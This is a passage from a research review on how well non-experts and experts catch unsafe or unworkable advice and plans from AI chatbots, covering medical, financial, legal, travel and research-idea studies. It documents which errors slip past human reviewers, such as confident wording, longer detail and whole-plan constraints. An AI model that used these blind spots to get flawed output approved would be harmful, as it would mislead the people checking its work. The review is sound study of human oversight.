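Across all five complaints, participants accepted 23% of the inaccurate answers and 75% of the accurate ones. d′ is about 1.4 if neutral responses count as rejections and about 1.3 if they don't. Either way, participants could tell good advice from bad about as well as those in the gripper puzzle could tell whether a plan would work, even though nobody had taught them the relevant medicine.

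Participants' age, confidence in understanding health information, and earlier use of a chatbot for medical questions made no significant difference to how much they trusted the advice. But their trust was two points lower on the seven-point scale when the advice was inaccurate.

The design may have made the errors easier to catch than they would be in ordinary use. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI service to write accurate and inaccurate versions of the conversations, and deliberate errors may be cruder than those a model makes when asked for an accurate answer. All participants saw the conversations in the same order, and the inaccurate answer was always the second of three about a complaint, so they could compare the inaccurate answer about chest pain, for example, with the sensible advice they had just read. Participants accepted the last two inaccurate answers, on heartburn and fever,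 less often than the first three, so practice may also have helped. The researchers decided which answers were accurate, and no clinician checked their decisions.

The question topics may explain part of the gap between 23% and 87%. Denecke and Gabarron chose complaints they expected participants to understand easily. The study by Shekar and colleagues included questions about whether cannabis interacts with two blood pressure drugs and a pacemaker, and whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. On the surgery question, GPT-3 replied that the operation might help but was not guaranteed to. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drainage tube. Most people have had heartburn and know roughly what helps, but few know where air under the skin comes from. The same pattern appears within the newer survey, where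 people accepted the bad advice on heartburn least often and the bad advice on headache with visual disturbance most often. However, the survey had only five inaccurate answers, so differences in their wording could explain this result.

Patients can also be right to approve. In *Comparison of artificial intelligence-generated and physician-generated patient education materials*, 50 patients compared two leaflets on early diabetic kidney disease, one by a physician and one by Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot 4.0, without knowing who wrote them. Thirty patients found the chatbot's leaflet as good as the physician's or better, and they rated the two about equally safe. Their approval agreed with that of experts, who had already given these two leaflets their highest scores. But neither leaflet was known to be bad, so the comparison can't show whether the patients would have caught a dangerous instruction.

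### How often the advice is unsafe to begin with

These differences in skill matter more when more of the advice is unsafe. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians reviewed 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions about primary care. They judged 5% of the answers from Anthropic's Claude unsafe, compared with 13% each for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3. No lay people took part, and all four chatbots now have successors.

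If we use inaccurate answers as a proxy for unsafe ones, we can combine the 13% figure with the approval rates from the two lay studies. At the rates found by Shekar and colleagues, 12% of the answers that readers approve would be unsafe, so their screening would barely reduce the danger. At the rates found by Denecke and Gabarron, about 4% would be unsafe. Readers like those in the second study would be a useful safeguard, although they would also reject a quarter of the good advice.

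Physicians differ on how common serious errors are in AI medical answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports that clinicians generally found occasional inaccuracies but no major harmful errors, although one study found a small number of potentially harmful answers. In *AI-assisted decision-making in mild traumatic brain injury*, emergency specialists found critical errors in 5 of 17 ChatGPT answers about minor head injuries. They rated these five much lower for scientific adequacy but did not find them significantly harder to understand. With so few answers, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in clarity, but it gives lay readers little reason to expect dangerous advice to be confusing.

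### Financial advice that suits someone else

Financial advice can be correct in general but wrong for a particular client, just as a plan can be wrong for a robot with a faulty gripper. A volatile stock is a reasonable investment for some people but a bad one for a retiree who lives on the dividends. The retiree can buy it without difficulty, and the loss may come years later.

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 60 people from a university who were interested in investing. Each played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious one who wants regular dividends. An adviser built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four shares, one at a time. The participant ranked the shares by how much they would like to invest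 in each. The correct ranking was based on a financial expert's scores, which counted how many of the investor's three criteria each share met.

The researchers measured how well the rankings agreed with a correlation, which would be −1 if one order were the reverse of the other. In the part of the study with 29 participants, everyone tried two advisers. With an adviser that knew nothing about the investor's preferences, the average correlation was 0.11. With one that used the preferences it had collected, it was 0.31. That average hides a large difference:

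- When the adviser had recorded more than half of the preferences correctly, the correlation was 0.48.
- When it had not, the correlation was −0.23, so participants tended to put unsuitable shares above suitable ones.

The participants did not seem to notice which adviser was better. They rated their trust in each adviser's knowledge of the shares at 5.69 out of 7. Only one of seven ratings differed significantly between the advisers. Participants scored the adviser that used their preferences 5.97 for how well it provided financial knowledge, and the other 5.52. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that users have no protection if such an adviser makes a mistake, because they lack the skill to judge its advice.

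The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The overall difference between the two advisers, 0.31 against 0.11, was not statistically significant, so participants may have rated them similarly because they were similar in quality. The evidence is stronger in the cases where the adviser had recorded the preferences well. There, the better adviser's advantage was significant, yet participants trusted its competence no more than the other's. The published averages suggest that the worrying figure of −0.23 comes from about seven people. All the participants were also playing a role, whereas real investors know their own rent and savings and might notice if an adviser had misunderstood them.

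The study does not give the share of unsafe recommendations that people accepted. Participants did make better choices when the adviser had the right information about them, even though they couldn't recognize good advice.

### Legal advice without a verdict on accuracy

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments with 288 lay people in Britain. Participants read 18 short legal cases about traffic, planning and property, half with advice from GPT-4o and half with advice from lawyers who specialized in these areas. They rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9.

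When participants did not know who had written the advice, they gave the model's advice an average score of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. The gap was smaller in a repeat with new participants, at 7.08 against 6.82. It almost disappeared when participants were told the source. In the third experiment, participants guessed the source somewhat better than chance. Given one text of each kind, they would correctly identify which was which 59% of the time.

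Schneiders and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the advice, so we don't know whether participants were wrong to be willing to act on the model's advice. Recognizing a lawyer's writing is also a different skill from recognizing a legal error. The experiments therefore provide neither a false acceptance rate nor a d′ for unsafe advice, and the preference they found was small. They show that lay people are willing to act on legal advice whose source they don't know, with average ratings near 7 out of 9.

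One case shows the kind of knowledge a lay reader would need. A council had refused a man permission for a metal fence and told him to build a plain timber one. The model advised him to comply in order to avoid fines. The lawyer wrote that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain height requirements, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a conservation area or national park. By the lawyer's account, someone who followed the model's advice might give up a fence he was entitled to build. He would probably never find out, because nothing would go wrong while he put up the timber one.

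### From single answers to whole plans

These studies tested lay people on separate answers, leaflets and share recommendations. None asked them to judge a complete treatment, diet or exercise plan, a laboratory protocol, or a robot's instructions. *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review, describes the closest experiment on exercise. Expert and lay raters preferred motivational messages from a GPT model to those from health professionals and lay people. However, a message that encourages someone to walk more is not a training plan, and the experiment measured only how good the messages seemed.

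Non-experts probably don't detect unsafe plans at the same rate as unsafe single answers. Two pieces of advice in a plan can each be safe alone but harmful together, like two drugs that interact. A study that shows people one answer at a time cannot test whether they notice this. A ten-step plan has 45 pairs of steps to consider, and readers may pay less attention by the end. On the other hand, if a plan has several faults, a reader only has to notice one of them to reject it.

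In the errands study by He and colleagues, 84% of the people who could only read a flawed currency plan trusted it. This is the closest thing to a measurement on whole plans, but the flaw was costly rather than physically dangerous, so it would be rash to apply the figure to a plan for medication or for a warehouse robot.

There are individual cases of plans that put people in physical danger. *AI is sending people to places that don't exist*, a 2025 BBC report, describes two tourists in Peru who intended to hike alone to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". They showed the description to Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, who runs a trekking company and had overheard them talking. He told the BBC that the canyon does not exist and that its name combines two places unrelated to the description. The tourists had paid nearly $160 to get to a rural road near Mollepata, without a guide or a real destination.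 The incident record from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru* (2025), mentions potential physical danger as well as the financial loss.

The tourists' plan was impossible because the canyon does not exist. But they could still carry out all the earlier steps, including the journey to a remote part of the Andes. An impossible plan can therefore be unsafe if it takes people somewhere dangerous before it fails.

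Great Walks' *The perils of letting AI plan your next trip* retells another case, in which ChatGPT told a couple that the ropeway down a mountain ran until half past five. The station had closed by the time they tried to come down, and they were stranded at the top. One wrong time had made an otherwise workable plan unsafe. The couple could have caught the error by checking the operator's timetable, but not by common sense alone.

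Neither case shows how often such incidents happen. Journalists hear about travellers who got into trouble, but rarely about those who looked for the canyon on a map, could not find it, and changed their plans.

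## Which errors are missed, and why

Whether a reader notices a flaw in a plan depends on what they would have to know or do to see it. For example, noticing that a set of medicines adds up to an overdose takes more knowledge and work than noticing that a recipe leaves out turning on the oven.

### Seven kinds of error

The table sorts plan errors by what they demand of the reader. All the examples come from an imaginary plan for a dinner party.

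| Error | Example | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| A missing step that the reader fills in | "Put the salmon in the oven for 15 minutes", but no step turns the oven on | To notice that she supplied the step herself |
| An unmet precondition | "Whip the coconut milk", but nobody has chilled the tin | To know that warm coconut milk doesn't whip |
| A wrong quantity or parameter | Two tablespoons of baking soda where the cake needs two teaspoons | To know the right amount or look it up |
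| Steps that undo each other | Lay the table, then roll out the pastry on it | To remember what earlier steps achieved |
| A limit on the whole plan | Three dishes each need the only oven for an hour, and the guests arrive in two hours | To add up across steps |
| A hidden assumption | "Blend the soup", in a kitchen without a blender | To know this kitchen |
| An omitted hazard | Cook dried red kidney beans all day in a slow cooker | To know that the beans contain a toxin that low heat may not destroy |

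The salmon, coconut milk and soup steps all have the same formal fault, a precondition that does not hold. People can miss this fault because they know too much or too little. The reader knows ovens so well that she imagines turning this one on, but she may never have whipped coconut milk, and she would have to look in the cupboard for a blender.

Researchers have rarely counted missed errors by kind. In the errands study by He and colleagues, most people trusted both the repair plan, which had a hidden assumption, and the credit card plan, which had an unmet precondition. But each kind of error appeared in only one or two plans, so the study is weak evidence of which kind is harder to see. The nearest evidence on omitted hazards comes from the two studies of medical answers, whose false acceptance rates differed widely.

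Limits on a whole plan, such as a budget, look hard to check, though the studies of human judges did not test them separately. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of models' travel and shopping plans, includes a two-day itinerary to Nanjing for three people. To confirm the total of 2,923 yuan, a reader has to combine 14 prices, six of them per person, one per room and seven per car journey. The total is correct, but the party checks into its hotel at 7:56 in the morning, when many hotels have no room ready. A reader busy with the prices could easily miss this.

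Wrong figures can be impossible to spot from the plan alone. Zhang and colleagues describe an error in which an agent looks up a price of 100 yuan and writes 150 in the itinerary. Both prices are believable, so the reader would have to repeat the search to catch the error.

### Filling in the gaps

Huang and colleagues suspected that annotators overlooked the same common-sense actions that GPT-2 left out. Valmeekam and colleagues thought that people gave plausible plans the benefit of the doubt. Neither group measured how often this happens.

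Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4's block-stacking plans against two relaxed versions of the rules, which gives an idea of how much such generosity could matter. In one version, an action goes ahead even if its preconditions don't hold. In the other, actions add facts but never remove any. With both changes combined, the next situation is always the current one plus the facts the action adds (*s* ∪ add(*a*)).

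The researchers used this test to study GPT-4, but it also shows which plans a reader would approve if she assumed that every step would work and forgot that later steps can undo earlier ones. About 39% of the plans missed the goal even under the relaxed rules, so she would approve about 61%. Only about a third were valid with the ordinary prompts, so she would approve some 40% of the invalid plans. She would catch the rest just by comparing the steps' intended effects with the goal.

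### Confident wording and extra detail

The evidence on wording comes from other kinds of text, because the plan experiments did not vary a plan's wording while keeping its steps the same.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had language models answer a range of requests more or less assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers compared these marks with their own. The crowdworkers were less likely to spot factual errors in the more assertive answers. The models are long out of date, but the finding may still apply because it concerns how people judge answers.

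Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found a similar effect with factual questions. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. They generally overestimated the model's accuracy. Wording that expressed doubt made them less confident, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate.

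Assertive wording could have an especially strong effect in plans because their steps are usually commands, such as "Close the valve", with no natural place for "I think". This is a guess based on the form of plans. A study could test it by adding expressions of doubt to selected steps.

Huang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on length by reporting the average number of steps in six sets of household plans. Codex was an OpenAI model for writing computer code, and the "translated" plans were reworded for the simulator.

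| Who wrote the plans | Average number of steps | "Yes" answers from annotators | Plans the simulator could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.24 | 29% | 39% |
| Codex, translated | 7.13 | 55% | 79% |
| Codex | 7.22 | 65% | 18% |
| GPT-3, translated | 7.36 | 66% | 73% |
| People | 9.66 | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-3 | 9.72 | 78% | 8% |

The approval rates rise in the same order as the number of steps, while the share of plans that would run does not. This is what one would expect if people took detail as a sign of quality, but it does not show that length persuaded the annotators. A longer plan is also less likely to leave out something necessary, GPT-2 often repeated an example plan for a different task, and some of the differences in length are tiny.

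Models still write more steps than people do. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, plan 104 tasks on live websites. Its plans averaged 5.5 steps, compared with 3.0 in plans based on experts' notes. It left out only 4.2% of the steps in the human plans, but 29.4% of its own steps matched none of them. Another language model did the matching, so the percentages are approximate. For a task that involved finding a video game guide, the model added a step for what to do if no suitable guide turned up. A reader might take such a step as a sign of careful planning, sometimes correctly.

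Resemblance to a human plan was also a poor guide to whether a plan would work. After the agent tried a website and revised its plan once, exact matches with human steps fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, but the agent completed more of its planned steps. A reader who prefers the plan that looks more like a human's could therefore choose the worse one.

### The feeling of understanding

People often think they know how something works until they have to explain it. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked participants to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote detailed explanations and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, as many discovered gaps in their understanding.

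It is less clear that the illusion of explanatory depth applies to plans. Rozenblit and Keil found it to be far stronger for explanations than for facts, stories or procedures, and a plan is a procedure. A person who says she knows how to make an omelette probably does. But to judge someone else's plan, she often has to know why a step is there and what would happen without it. Someone may know the steps for bleeding a radiator but not why the heating should be off first.

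The illusion is therefore a plausible reason why non-experts miss unmet preconditions and hazards, but the evidence for it comes from studies of devices. In the plan experiments, nobody asked participants to explain how a plan would work and then rate it again.

### Time, memory and attention

A reader has to remember the first of two steps when she reaches the second to notice that they undo each other. The gripper puzzle relied on memory in a similar way. But Chen and colleagues did not compare short plans with long ones or limit one group's time, so their study cannot show how many errors came from forgetting.

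An older experiment suggests that memory is only part of the problem. In *The Illusion of Knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) asked people to find contradictions in short texts. Many readers missed the contradiction even though the conflicting sentences were next to each other, and they rated their understanding of the text as high. If people can overlook a conflict between neighbouring sentences when they are searching for one, they may well overlook a conflict between step 2 and step 9 when they are only approving a plan.

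Longer plans also give models more chances to make mistakes. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, models' scores declined as trips grew from two to seven days. The longest plans may therefore contain the most errors, and hurried readers are likely to skim them.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied it with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that the aid failed to report, and they sometimes followed its advice even when it contradicted instruments that were always right. Participants without the aid monitored better.

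There is little evidence on whether automation bias makes people miss errors in plans. Valmeekam and colleagues mention it as a possible danger because a few participants accepted wrong suggestions from GPT-4. But they did not show the same wrong plans to another group and say that a person wrote them, so the mistakes may have had nothing to do with trust in machines. In the legal advice experiments by Schneiders and colleagues, people slightly preferred the model's advice when they didn't know its source, and knowing the source almost removed that preference. A simple preference for machines would have increased it.

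Automation bias may matter more after long use. The aid in the flight simulator was usually right, and participants had time to learn this. Someone who has approved 50 good plans from the same assistant is in a similar position. Most of the plan experiments, however, showed people fewer than ten plans.

### What better models get wrong

As models improve, obvious errors, such as an impossible first step, should become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining errors should be ones that only someone with domain knowledge would notice. Analyses from 2026 support the first prediction better than the second.

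Armony and colleagues tested eight models between June and September 2026 on puzzles with fully specified rules. We can calculate from their results how many of each model's invalid plans could run from start to finish but did not reach the goal.

| Model | Valid plans | Plans that could run | Share of invalid plans that could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% | 65% | 24% |
| GPT 6 Sol | 52% | 73% | 44% |
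| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 59% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 64% | 39% |
| Qwen3 14B | 11% | 21% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 8% | 18% | 11% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5% | 14% | 9% |

The four weaker models are small enough to run on a researcher's own machines, and only 9% to 14% of their invalid plans broke no rule. For the four stronger models, the share was 24% to 44%. In a puzzle about satellite observations, 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans could run but only 39% reached the goal, so nearly all its failures there were of this less obvious kind. Across all the puzzles, though, most of each model's invalid plans contained an impossible action. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers left out about a third of the 16,000 attempts, which produced no usable plan.

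Errors that simple edits can fix seem to have become less common over time. Armony and colleagues tried to repair invalid plans with edits such as swapping object names or moving steps around. On the easiest block and delivery problems, this raised the success rate by 27.6% for models from 2025 but only 11.1% for newer models. The smaller gain could also reflect a higher initial success rate, which would leave fewer plans to repair.

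None of this shows that people need more domain knowledge to catch the remaining errors. The puzzles come with all their rules, so a patient reader has enough information to check a plan. When a plan can be carried out but doesn't reach the goal, the user who set the goal may be well placed to notice, provided she can work out what the plan's final result would be.

Work on agents comes closer to the second part of the prediction. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used language models to classify 6,967 mistakes that human annotators identified in agents' work on software and computer tasks. Invalid commands and other faulty actions were the largest group, at 45.1%, so obvious errors had not disappeared. But only 35% of these were new mistakes, and the rest followed from something that went wrong earlier. In comparison,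 75% of errors about tools and the environment, such as assuming that a program was installed, were new, as were 69% of reasoning errors.

A person who reads a plan before it runs can catch only these sources, because the invalid commands come later. She would need to know which programs are on the computer or see that the overall approach cannot work. However, Rahman and colleagues do not compare older models with newer ones, so they can't show that hidden assumptions are a growing share of agents' mistakes. Agents also still make simpler omissions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists missing prerequisite actions among their planning errors.

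Some failures happen when a model carries out a plan, so a reader could approve a sound plan and still see it fail. When Aghzal and colleagues gave GPT-5 nano the human plans to follow, it completed only 36.4% of the tasks, because it often clicked the wrong things or repeated actions that had no effect.

In travel planning, the errors that remain often concern the plan as a whole. Zhang and colleagues examined 80 failed travel plans by Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when they ran the test. Some plans had several errors, and readers would need more than domain knowledge to catch them. The researchers counted 101 cases where parts of a plan didn't fit together, such as overlapping times, and 86 conflicts with unstated facts, such as booking four people on a flight with two seats left. Noticing an overlap takes patience more than expertise, and catching the flight error requires checking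 how many seats are left.

Plans from better models may also be harder to check because each flawed plan has fewer flaws. Zhang and colleagues scored travel plans in eight areas of basic feasibility, including opening hours, travel times and costs. GPT-5.2, the best model in their test, failed in about 1.4 areas per flawed plan, while the weakest failed in about five. Suppose a reader has a 30% chance of noticing each flaw, independently of the others. She would wrongly accept 17% of plans with five flaws, 49% of those with two, and 70% of those with one, even though each flaw is equally easy to notice.

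## How expert and non-expert judgements compare

When non-experts approve plans that cannot work, asking experts helps only if they judge the same plans differently and their verdicts are closer to what would happen. In a few studies, experts and non-experts rated the same material, though this was mostly advice and short answers rather than whole plans. Researchers have tested whether experts are right by comparing their judgements with those of other experts and, for research projects, with the results.

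### Dietitians, psychologists and lay users

For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues wrote 25 requests for advice about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo both answered each one. Ten registered dietitians chose the better answer to each diet request, and ten clinical psychologists did the same for mental health. Ten lay people per field made the same choices, as did GPT-4, acting as an LLM judge (a language model that rates the output of other models).

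| Who agreed on the better answer | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |
| Lay people with GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

Lay people agreed with GPT-4 more often than the experts did. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert slightly raised its agreement with the real experts and slightly lowered its agreement with the lay people.

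The table does not show how often lay people agreed with experts, but the other rates put limits on it. Each question had only two answers, so everyone who disagreed with GPT-4 on a question picked the same alternative. For diet, lay people differed from GPT-4 on 20% of the choices and dietitians on 36%. If those differences never fell on the same question, lay people and dietitians disagreed 56% of the time. If they overlapped as much as possible, the figure is 16%. Lay people and dietitians therefore agreed between 44% and 84% of the time, and might have agreed as often as dietitians did with each other. The range for mental health is 40% to 80%.

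The sample may also be smaller than it looks. Every rate that involves GPT-4 is a multiple of 4%, as one would expect if the researchers compared one choice per group, such as the majority's, on each of the 25 questions. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference between lay people and experts, but the gap between 64% and 80% would then come from only four questions and could easily be due to chance.

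### What the experts noticed

The experts' comments are more informative than the percentages. One dietitian objected to a misleading claim that carbohydrates alone raise a health risk. Another thought an answer for someone with diabetes should have explained the dangers of the ketogenic diet, which contains very little carbohydrate. A psychologist called one answer harmful because it told the person what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and praised answers for following the request or giving plenty of detail.

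Szymanski and colleagues compared the experts' reasons with GPT-4's, not with lay people's, so it is unclear which of these faults lay people missed. The comments still suggest three ways an expert's judgement of a plan can differ from a lay person's.

Suppose a model writes a week of meals for a man with advanced kidney disease, and the plan replaces table salt with a salt substitute. A dietitian can see a fault that he could not, because she knows that many substitutes contain potassium, which his kidneys may not be able to remove.

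Both notice that the meals take two hours a day to cook, but they weigh this fault differently. He considers it a nuisance, while she has seen patients abandon such plans and thinks it is the main problem. One psychologist made a similar judgement about length, preferring a short answer because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. GPT-4 tended to treat extra detail as a strength.

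The dietitian and the patient may also pay attention to different qualities. For example, she may look for a follow-up blood test while he looks for food he likes. In the study, experts valued answers that referred people to a professional or took account of their culture. GPT-4, which also judged the answers, favoured referrals too.

Only the disagreement over the salt substitute shows that the patient doesn't know something about what the plan would do. If he rejects the meals because he hates fish, he may disagree with the dietitian without being mistaken.

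### Crowdworkers and experts on the same pairs

MultiPref is a much larger set of comparisons, with 10,461 pairs of model answers to all kinds of requests. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two people with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair. The 227 annotators recorded which answer they preferred overall, and which was more helpful, more truthful and less harmful.

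*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the experts with the crowdworkers using only the 2,885 pairs on which both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers agreed with each other. This avoided having to choose a rule for settling disagreements within a group, a choice that can change the results a great deal. Jha did the same for MT-Bench, another set of human ratings, in which the people who built the benchmark and a group of outside experts had judged the same pairs.

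| Dataset | Groups compared | Pairs of answers | Groups reached different verdicts | Groups chose opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Experts and crowdworkers | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| MT-Bench | Benchmark authors and outside experts | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% |

In MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers preferred opposite answers in about 9% of cases. In another 14.4%, one group called a tie and the other preferred one of the answers. Disagreement is probably more common in the dataset as a whole, because these rates come from cases where the members of each group agreed with each other, and those cases tend to be easier.

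Across the whole dataset, the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports agreement of 0.268 among MultiPref annotators, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A crowdworker who disagrees with one expert may therefore agree with another.

Both groups in MT-Bench had relevant skills, yet they chose opposite winners almost as often as experts and crowdworkers did in MultiPref. The datasets cover different tasks, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but some of the disagreement in MultiPref could appear between any two small groups. Dividing the four MultiPref annotators into two mixed pairs, each with an expert and a crowdworker, could test this. If the mixed pairs chose opposite winners less often than the experts and crowdworkers did, the difference would be easier to attribute to expertise.

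Despite these disagreements, expert and crowdworker labels ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, because many of the differences cancelled out across thousands of answers. The matching rankings are useful to a company comparing models, but the cancelling doesn't help someone about to follow one particular plan.

Jha also tested three LLM judges, all of which agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Szymanski and colleagues found a similar pattern. A non-expert who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on a plan may therefore get one closer to her own than a specialist's would be. Both teams suggest that training on ordinary people's preferences might explain this, but neither tested the explanation.

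MultiPref could also help to separate the three kinds of difference. If experts and crowdworkers disagree mostly about which answer is more truthful, the experts may be finding more faults. If they agree about truthfulness but prefer different answers overall, they probably weigh the faults differently or care about other qualities. Jha's figures do not separate these cases, so they can't show how often the crowdworkers missed an error.

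### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

When experts correct other people's judgements, the choice of expert matters. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to invented messages about mental health. The answers came from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. After a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales, each psychiatrist rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm.

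The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. A common convention classes values below 0.40 as poor agreement.

The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer stated the model's limits. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2, including 163 of the 170 answers that Expert A scored 4. The two disagreed about what a good answer must contain. In interviews, C reported giving high marks only when the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

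The psychiatrists' broader priorities also differed. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B was more concerned with whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat and not try again. Expert C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances. Averaging one psychiatrist's 4 with another's 2 gives a 3, which in this case would reflect neither one's standard.

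Raters disagreed most about some of the most dangerous subjects. Individual ratings differed from the average by about 0.60 points for answers that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD.

These differences are smaller than the correlations might suggest. When most answers are similar in quality, even modest differences between raters produce a low correlation. The paper also describes the harm scales in two opposite ways. In the methods, 5 is the best score on every scale, but in the results a higher score means more harm, so it is unclear whether C, whose harm ratings averaged more than 4.7, thought the answers were dangerous or safe.

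Each psychiatrist gave 2,880 ratings, so tiredness may have contributed too. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* by Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), teaching experts who helped evaluate a chatbot complained of fatigue from repetitive tasks. But C's explanation suggests the long run of 2s was deliberate.

The study included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it cannot establish how much psychiatrists disagree in general. It does show that training, shared instructions and a practice session do not guarantee a common standard.

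### Research plans before and after execution

When experts and non-experts disagree about a plan, finding out who is right requires carrying it out. This is expensive, but researchers have done it with research ideas in their own field. A research idea is a kind of plan because it describes a method to build, experiments to run and a result to aim for.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways to word and organize the instructions given to language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a program based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written 24. The researchers received ideas at random within their preferred topics and were not told who had written them. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about the results.

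Experts had already rated the ideas on paper. A similar group of 58 experts then reviewed the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

| Quality | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
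| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas before anyone carried them out, but the AI ideas lost that advantage after execution. The reviewers' estimates of effectiveness were about right for the human ideas and nearly two points too high for the AI ideas.

The human ideas scored higher in the end, but none of the final differences was statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on all four qualities, and these differences were statistically significant. Researchers were assigned ideas at random, so the larger fall is unlikely to be the result of them picking the most overrated ones.

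Even when the average forecast was accurate, reviewers were not good at predicting which ideas would succeed. An idea's scores before and after execution were weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, excitement scores were moderately negatively correlated, so the ideas that sounded most exciting tended to produce less exciting projects.

The reviews suggest why. Before execution, experts often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected people of giving plausible plans a similar benefit of the doubt, though the judges here were specialists. Attention to other qualities may also have contributed, since reviewers in the earlier study of the same ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), seemed to focus more on novelty and excitement.

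Once reviewers could see the results, they noticed weak performance, missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measures and high computing requirements. Some of these faults were visible only in the results, but an expert could have questioned a missing comparison or high computing requirements after reading only the proposal.

A few AI ideas also needed resources the researchers lacked. One proposed asking native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's output, and a reviewer praised this as a possible major contribution. To save time and money, the researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human ratings. Researchers replaced human studies in this way for six AI ideas. Excluding those six did not change the main findings, so the substitutions explain only a small part of the fall in scores.

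### Can researchers predict which idea will work?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts a simpler task. They showed them two published ideas for achieving the same goal, such as improving a model's reasoning, and asked which would perform better in tests. The set contained 45 difficult pairs across five topics, and five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each pair. The researchers took about nine minutes per judgement, and 68% had published on the topic.

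The majority of the five was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about chance level. The best researchers on each topic together scored 60%, but Wen and colleagues identified them from their scores on the same test, so nobody could have picked them out for advice without knowing the results.

Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more often than they would have by chance. If five people voted by tossing coins, each would agree with the majority about 69% of the time on average, because each person's own vote helps to determine the majority.

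The researchers often misjudged pairs in which the more mathematical idea performed worse. They may have taken mathematical complexity as a sign of quality, as a non-expert might with a long and detailed plan.

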